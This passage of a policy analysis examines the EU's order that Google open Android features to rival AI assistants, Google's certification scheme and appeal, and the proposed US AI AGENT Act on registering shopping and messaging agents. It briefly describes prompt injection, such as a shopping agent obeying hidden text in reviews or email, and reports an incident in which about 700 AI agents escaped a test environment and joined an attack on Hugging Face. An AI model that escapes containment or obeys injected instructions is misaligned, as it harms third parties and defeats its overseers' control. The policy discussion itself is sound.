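The Commission dropped the feature that let apps contribute to the phone's own suggestions, and now treats access to Google apps such as Gmail as part of structured integration. *Keeping the Gate* still counts twelve features, apparently because it lists access to Google's apps separately.

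The draft also specified more often which programming interfaces (APIs) Google must provide, while the final version mostly requires an equivalent result, such as the ability to store a wake word. A developer can easily check whether an interface exists and works as documented, but showing that a rival gets the same results as Gemini takes repeated tests on many phones. However, a rule about results stops Google from offering an interface that meets the specification but runs slowly. With fewer public reports, rivals will also find it harder to spot problems before the August deadline.

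### Google's objections

Google accepts the idea of a qualification process but wants more control over it. Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that Google and the phone makers know the most about threats and are directly responsible for users, so these companies should keep the final say over approval, suspension and revocation. Outside certifiers would only advise them.

Google says that certifiers could otherwise admit apps "without any oversight" by Google. That is hard to reconcile with the measures described in *Keeping the Gate*, which let Google approve the certifiers, suspend assistants and revoke certifications. Google may mean that it cannot review each approval before the assistant gets access. If so, the disagreement is about who decides first, and Google is the worst placed to decide impartially because every approval creates a competitor for Gemini.

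The warning about prompt injection is better founded. An assistant with the restricted features has the same combination of abilities that allowed the supplier contracts to leak in the earlier example, but across a whole phone rather than two office tools. Google adds that technical standards are immature. ETSI, a European standards body, published its baseline security requirements for AI only in December 2025, and they do not yet cover agents in detail.

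Google's post includes figures such as $442 billion lost to scams in a year and more than 22,000 AI-related complaints to the FBI, with losses of nearly $893 million. These figures are less relevant because most of the scams presumably involved no assistant with deep access to a phone. Outsiders cannot measure how dangerous such access is while so few assistants have it. Google could help by publishing how often Gemini has made harmful mistakes with the same features.

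Twelve security specialists signed the post to support closer consultation with their profession. At least four of them work for testing or certification companies, which know the subject well and would gain business from a stricter process.

Google makes a strong point about ambient data, which any app may request without certification. An app that watches the screen can read passwords, bank balances and login codes. It is puzzling that the Commission restricted context-aware intelligence but not the raw stream, since the two share some of the same information. But the access need not be "hidden", as Google's post calls it, because rivals get it under the same rules on consent and user awareness as Google. For Gemini, Google's *Android's Agentic Future* describes a notification that the user cannot dismiss, and a planned record of which assistants were active and which apps they used in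 the past 24 hours. Android could apply both to every assistant.

Google also has a reasonable worry that scammers, who already talk people into installing harmful apps, could use the bypass to talk them into switching on screen automation. A one-day waiting period, or a block on changing the setting during a phone call, would make that harder while still letting users turn it on. Such measures could not be so strict that they amount to a ban, since the Commission forbids unnecessary friction.

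Apple (2026) objected to the April draft on similar grounds. It argued that the Commission relied too heavily on consent screens, because users cannot keep track of many interacting permissions, and that the draft gave Google no way to exclude a company it knew to be acting unlawfully. Certification and suspension now address much of the second objection for the five restricted features. Apple has an interest in the outcome because Article 6(7) also applies to the iPhone.

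Both companies argue that operating system makers have incentives to protect users, and that outside developers lack these incentives. But a developer whose assistant leaks email will also lose customers, and system makers' incentives have not always been enough to protect users. For example, phone makers' own software has installed unwanted apps on Android phones.

*Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (Colville, 2026) treats the two companies' warnings as lobbying, but they can still be partly right. *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says* (Hirst, 2026) reports that Commissioner Ribera said consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of data they share. She went too far, because no assistant maker can promise that while prompt injection has no complete fix.

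### Objections to Google's role

Other critics think Google already has too much control. According to Neowin, the Free Software Foundation Europe asked the Commission not to make access depend on registration, authorisation or a contract with Google. Requiring certification for the five features that matter most to an assistant goes against that request. Even if their code is sound and open to inspection, volunteers who publish a free assistant may have no company, assessment budget or written procedures, and would then have to rely on the bypass.

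*Keeping the Gate* compares the scheme with Apple's notarisation of apps sold outside its store. The more serious concern is that Google could protect Gemini by delaying rivals without refusing any of them. It could set a vague condition, ask for more evidence, approve few certifiers and require a new assessment after each update. Each step might look reasonable, and the Commission would have to examine them one by one. There is no evidence yet that Google will do this, and the four-week limit makes it harder, but the February draft will show how precise Google is willing to be.

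### Tiered access and a trusted intermediary

*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, proposes opening app-level features to everyone and reserving deep system access for products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The Commission's final decision has a similar structure, with six features open to all and five that require certification. The main difference is that EPICENTER would base certification on a general EU law, while Google writes the terms of the current certification.

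That would remove much of Google's conflict of interest, but it might not test the right things. The Cyber Resilience Act covers every kind of connected product, and a certificate showing that a developer encrypts data and fixes bugs promptly is little evidence that its assistant would ignore instructions in a malicious email. The Act's main duties were also not due to apply until December 2027, four months after Google's deadline. A public test designed for agents would combine the better parts of both schemes if outside certifiers applied it to Gemini and its rivals alike. Google could still suspend an assistant in an emergency, for a fixed number of days.

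Apple proposed that outside assistants send requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system instead of getting direct access. The agent would check each request against what the user had asked for before carrying it out. If hidden text told the shopping assistant to forward the manager's email, the trusted agent could refuse because she had asked only for toner. This could prevent some attacks that no certificate would. On Android, however, the trusted agent would presumably be Google's. It would see every request its competitors made, and a rival could never complete a task that Google's agent handled badly or declined.

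### Google's appeal

Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul all or part of the decision. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as T-639/26. Google argues the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for European users, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

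The court may also have to consider how far Article 6(7) reaches. ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, objected in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) that the April draft used rules for an operating system to reshape the separate market for AI services. Apple similarly argued that the Commission cannot demand access to software that Android does not control, or access for uses that Google does not pursue itself. The final version is somewhat narrower. It covers Google's apps only through operating system channels, and built-in models only if other developers can already use them.

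An appeal does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension. Without such an order, Google must still publish its draft certification terms by 1 February 2027, probably long before the court rules on the appeal.

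## The proposed AI AGENT Act

Google's certification scheme puts a private company in charge of a list that its competitors need to be on. US Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a public list instead. Agent makers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The largest online platforms would then have to admit registered agents or explain to the FTC why they refused.

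Warner released a discussion draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes four main parts of the introduced bill: a right to appoint an agent, a duty on platforms to connect with agents, duties that agents owe their users, and the FTC register. All four were also in the June draft, and both versions are 25 pages long, so Warner probably changed little.

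The bill has poor prospects for now. The official Senate record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows no sign of action by the Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027. Warner has promoted a similar idea since 2019, when he first introduced the ACCESS Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). LegisTrack's *ACCESS Act of 2025* shows that the latest version had a Republican co-sponsor, Josh Hawley, but Congress has never passed the act.

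### Which platforms would have to admit agents

The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) applies to online services that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The ACCESS Act's threshold was 100 million monthly users (PolicyRisk, *ACCESS Act of 2025*). The draft would almost certainly cover Amazon's store, but a small toner shop could still turn agents away.

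The draft covers retail, communications, social media, personal finance and AI services. ChatGPT might therefore have to admit outside agents, but the draft does not define "customer", so it is unclear whether people with free accounts count. It is also uncertain whether the Act would apply to large banks, because the FTC has no general power over banks and the draft explicitly extends the agency's reach only to common carriers, such as phone companies. A phone's operating system fits the definition poorly, so the Act might not help an assistant that needs to read the screen.

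The bill would let users of a covered platform appoint one or more agents to shop, manage posts and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". Agents would connect through an interface that the platform maintains for them. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's agent does on Amazon.

### Registration before review

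An agent's provider would have to register before the agent could use a platform's interface. The FTC could accept self-attestation, in which the provider declares that it meets the Act's requirements. The FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

The draft is unclear about whether the agent could work during those 180 days. Access depends on registration, not on a completed evaluation, so the agent could probably start at once. A dishonest provider might then have access to users' accounts for almost six months before anyone checked its declaration. If the FTC instead made all providers wait for the evaluation, an honest start-up could lose half a year, whereas Google has to assess an assistant within four weeks.

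*AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, justifies registration with the example of "This Is Your Digital Life", the app that collected Facebook data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The example also shows a weakness of self-attestation, because the app's maker had presented it as academic research and could have made the same false declaration to the FTC. The FTC could reduce this risk by letting new agents search and fill shopping baskets immediately, but barring them from paying or changing settings until someone has evaluated them. The draft already lets the FTC set narrower permissions for sensitive uses.

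The FTC could also recognise independent certifiers, which would publish standards and reassess agents periodically. No single platform or agent provider could own a certifier or supply most of its revenue. This is a better safeguard than Google's scheme, in which Google approves the certifiers. But a certifier could get 30% of its revenue from each of three platforms and still count as independent. A cap on the combined share from all platforms would prevent this.

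A certificate would create a presumption, rebuttable with evidence, that the agent meets its duties. It would not guarantee access, because each platform could also set its own security standards.

### What agents would owe their users

The duties resemble those of a lawyer or financial adviser. For the office manager's toner order, they would work roughly like this:

| Duty | Example |
|---|---|
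| Care | The agent checks that the cartridge fits the printer, as a sensible person would |
| Loyalty | It does not choose a more expensive shop because that shop pays its provider |
| Security | It protects her login and card details |
| Records | It logs each action and shows her the log if she asks |
| No secondary use of data | Its provider does not use her order for advertising, profiling or sale |
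| No unauthorised handover | It does not pass the task to another company's agent without her explicit permission |

Users could not waive these duties. Meta, for example, could not offer Muse for free in return for permission to target advertising based on what people buy. The Office of Senator Mark Warner suggests that providers could charge users, show advertising that is not based on personal profiles, or perhaps earn commissions from shops.

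Commissions would be hard to police. Suppose one shop sells a cartridge for $74, and another sells the same cartridge for $78 and pays the agent's provider a 5% commission. An agent that chose the second shop would cost the user $4 and earn its provider $3.90, which would be a clear breach. If the two cartridges were different brands, the provider could claim that the agent had expected the user to prefer the second. Goodman (2026) warns in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that an honest mistake about a user's wishes may be difficult to distinguish from self-preferencing.

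Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, also doubts that anyone can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted. But the draft requires only a record of what the agent did. A log showing that the agent ordered forty cartridges after the manager asked for one would help settle a dispute with the shop, even if nobody could explain the error.

### What platforms would owe agents

Platforms would have to offer their interfaces on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A platform with its own agent would have to give competing agents functionally equivalent access. It would also have to give notice of changes and publish documentation within 120 days of the Act becoming law. But NIST would have 180 days to identify technical standards, so platforms might have to rebuild their interfaces soon after documenting them.

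Platforms could limit requests and charge providers that exceeded the limit. The Office of Senator Mark Warner gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Any fee would have to be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and providers could ask the FTC to review it. Meta would have had trouble defending its WhatsApp fee under this rule, because it charged assistants for replies that other businesses could send for free.

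Amazon might argue that lost advertising revenue is a cost of providing access. If the FTC agreed, Amazon could charge agents for the sponsored listings they ignored, and the fee might drive most of them away. The Act could prevent this by limiting "cost" to expenses such as computing, support and fraud.

Platforms would also write their own security and privacy standards, limited to what is reasonably necessary to address a threat. They would file the standards with the FTC, which would publish them. Platforms would therefore keep much of their control over admission, but agent makers could see the requirements in advance and challenge those that seemed designed to exclude them.

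### How a refusal would work

Suppose Amazon refuses the office manager's shopping agent on 1 March because the agent follows instructions hidden in product reviews.

1. Amazon sends the FTC a report on the refusal. The FTC publishes it without personal data or sensitive business information.
2. Amazon tells the provider why the agent failed.
3. The provider has 14 days, until 15 March, to fix the fault. Amazon can keep the agent out in the meantime.
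4. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may grant access if the refusal was "arbitrary, capricious, or not supported by the information submitted" by Amazon.

The draft puts the 14 days in square brackets, which usually means the drafters have not settled on a figure. Two weeks might be enough to add a filter or remove a tool, but probably not to replace the agent's model. The draft also does not specify what happens if the provider fixes the fault on day 20.

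The lack of deadlines is a more serious problem. Amazon has no deadline for sending its reasons or rechecking the agent, and the FTC has none for deciding the appeal. A small company could win its appeal after a year and have no customers left. Requiring the FTC to decide within 30 days would help, as would giving the agent access to low-risk functions, such as product search, during the appeal.

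The FTC would also judge only whether Amazon had a reasonable basis for refusing, not whether the agent was safe enough. Amazon could usually find a successful attack to support a refusal, just as Google could to support suspending an assistant. Even so, Amazon offers agent makers no outside appeal today, and the published reports would let researchers count how often large platforms refuse agents and compare their reasons.

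### Fraud that has to happen more than once

A separate rule lets a platform revoke access if the provider has not registered, if the customer withdraws consent, or if the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". If "repeatedly" means that a platform must wait for a second fraud, it could not respond properly to an agent that emptied a thousand accounts in one night. The platform could probably block such an agent under its security standards, but the draft should make this explicit.

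The word "repeatedly" could also be unfair to large providers. An agent that places 10 million orders a month would be involved in 100 frauds a month even if only one order in 100,000 were fraudulent, and human shoppers might have a worse record. A fairer rule would compare the agent's fraud rate with that of ordinary customers and, in an emergency, let platforms suspend any agent for a few days while the FTC reviews the case.

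### The FTC's capacity and people who run their own agents

The draft counts a user who runs an agent only for herself as a provider. An OpenClaw user who wanted her agent to use Amazon's interface would therefore have to register with the FTC. She would also have to make sure the agent kept records for her and did not act against her interests, although she is the only person those duties protect.

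These users could overwhelm the FTC with registrations. If a tenth of the estimated 135,000 copies of OpenClaw led to a registration, the FTC would receive 13,500. If each took four hours to evaluate, the FTC would need about 50 full-time staff to finish within 180 days, not counting those needed for ChatGPT or Muse. Certifiers could share the work, but hobbyists might not be able to afford their fees.

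A simpler arrangement would let people register their own agents automatically, with limits on requests and spending. Those limits would have to be low enough that a fraudster would gain little by posing as thousands of hobbyists.

The FTC would also have to write its rules quickly. The Act would take effect within a year of becoming law, even if the rules were unfinished. By comparison, the detailed US open-banking rules came 14 years after the Dodd-Frank Act.

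Another concern is that a president could press the FTC to remove a disfavoured company from the register, which would let every large platform shut out that company's agents at once. Goodman notes that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. Clear grounds for removing a company and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this risk.

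### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

The draft bill does not divide losses among the user, the seller, the platform and the agent's provider. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill leaves such problems to a working group of nine federal agencies and departments, which would develop proposals on fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

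The FTC could still fine a provider that broke its duties, counting each affected user as a separate violation. The current maximum for knowingly breaking an FTC rule is a little over $50,000 per violation, so a fault affecting 1,000 users could in theory cost a start-up more than $50 million. But a fine does not automatically compensate the user. Hawley proposed at a Senate hearing on 30 September that technology companies be made liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

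When Warner introduced the bill, he cited an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment took part in the attack. Registration would not have prevented it, because the agents were not working for customers and did not ask for permission to enter. The incident better supports Warner's separate bill on testing advanced models.

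### The case for a right to delegate

Public registration has a precedent in the telephone network. Goodman compares the Act to *Carterfone*, a 1968 decision in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let customers attach other companies' devices to AT&T's network. AT&T responded by requiring customers to rent a protective connector from it. In the 1970s, the FCC replaced that requirement with a public registration scheme for devices that met technical standards. Agents are harder to test than phones were, because the text an agent reads can change what it does.

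Kapoor and colleagues expect an agent run by a platform to serve the platform's interests. Unlike a lawyer, who represents one client, a platform stands between buyers and sellers and takes a share of their dealings. Its agent would also learn far more about its user than a website can, and after a few years, switching to another agent would mean losing most of that knowledge. This would strengthen what they call "walled gardens", services that people stay with because they are hard to leave. They want "agent advocates" that act only for their users and could run on the user's own device.

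Goodman reads the Act's loyalty duty as covering platforms' own agents too, so the duty would address part of this problem even without outside agents. If the FTC could reliably make Amazon's assistant recommend the best toner, customers would have less need for a rival assistant. But loyalty is hard to verify, so giving competing agents access would be a useful backup. A customer who could ask a second agent might notice that the first had recommended an overpriced cartridge.

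Zhang and Xu make a narrower argument about investment. Before the office manager's agent can buy anything, its maker has to spend money adapting it to the platform. The platform can then threaten to block the agent unless the maker gives up a larger share of the gains. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and a maker that foresees it may never build the agent.

Zhang and Xu model the bargaining with the Shapley value. It considers every order in which the user, agent maker and platform could join the deal, and gives each the average of what it adds. In a simplified version, let $V$ be the value that all three create together and $w$ the value that the user and maker can create without the platform's consent. The platform's share is then

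$$\frac{V-w}{3},$$

and the user and the maker each get

$$\frac{V}{3}+\frac{w}{6}.$$

Suppose $V$ is $300,000. If the platform can veto the agent, $w$ is zero and each party gets $100,000. If the user has a right to delegate and $w$ is $240,000, the user and the maker get $140,000 each and the platform gets $20,000. The maker would spend $120,000 to adapt its agent only if the user had that right.

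An unconditional right would give makers too little financial reason to test their agents, because some of the harm an agent causes falls on other people. If $10,000 of testing would prevent $30,000 of fraud, but the maker would bear only $5,000 of the loss, the maker has no financial reason to run the tests. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer certification.

They also conclude that a right to delegate is more attractive when the user and the agent create most of the value, as they may in shopping, and that platform control is more attractive when privacy and harm to third parties matter more. On a social network, for example, an agent may read messages from friends who never agreed to it. The draft grants the same basic right for both kinds of service, although it forbids providers from reusing the friends' data.

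### The case against access duties

Opponents can argue that the market for agents is too young for such duties. Companies are still developing competing standards, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has missed its deadline for signed identity. If NIST had to choose protocols within 180 days, it might lock in a poor design. Some companies also admit agents without being legally required to. Agents can already buy from Shopify's catalogue, and if they bring in enough customers, Amazon may decide that its ban costs too much.

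This argument is fairly strong for shopping, because customers can easily buy toner elsewhere. It is weaker for messaging, because people cannot easily leave WhatsApp. Waiting is also risky because users may settle on the platforms' own assistants before rivals get access. The draft relies on the number of customers and does not distinguish between these markets, so a video service with 60 million subscribers and several strong competitors would have the same duties as a near-monopoly.

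The other main objection is that platforms need a reason to invest. In the bargaining example, the platform's share falls from $100,000 to $20,000. If serving agents safely costs the platform $50,000, it gains from doing so at the higher share and loses at the lower one. A law could force it to provide access, but it might then spend as little as possible on the interface and on detecting fraud. The draft makes this worse by allowing fees only for heavy use, because those fees may not cover the cost of building the interface. A small fee on every purchase, limited to actual costs, would solve that problem without letting the platform recover lost advertising revenue.

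Having to build one more interface is unlikely to make Amazon stop investing in its store, and it already spends money on blocking agents. A free social network that depends on advertising has more to lose if agents show users only the posts they want. It might start charging users or put more posts behind a subscription.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that requiring platforms to give agents access could also give attackers another way in. Goodman points out that the EU has struggled to enforce similar duties under the DMA. British open banking is a more encouraging example, but it began with a few large banks and a limited set of functions. Congress could start similarly, with product search and baskets that customers approve themselves, and collect figures on fraud and refusals before extending the right of access to messages and financial transactions.
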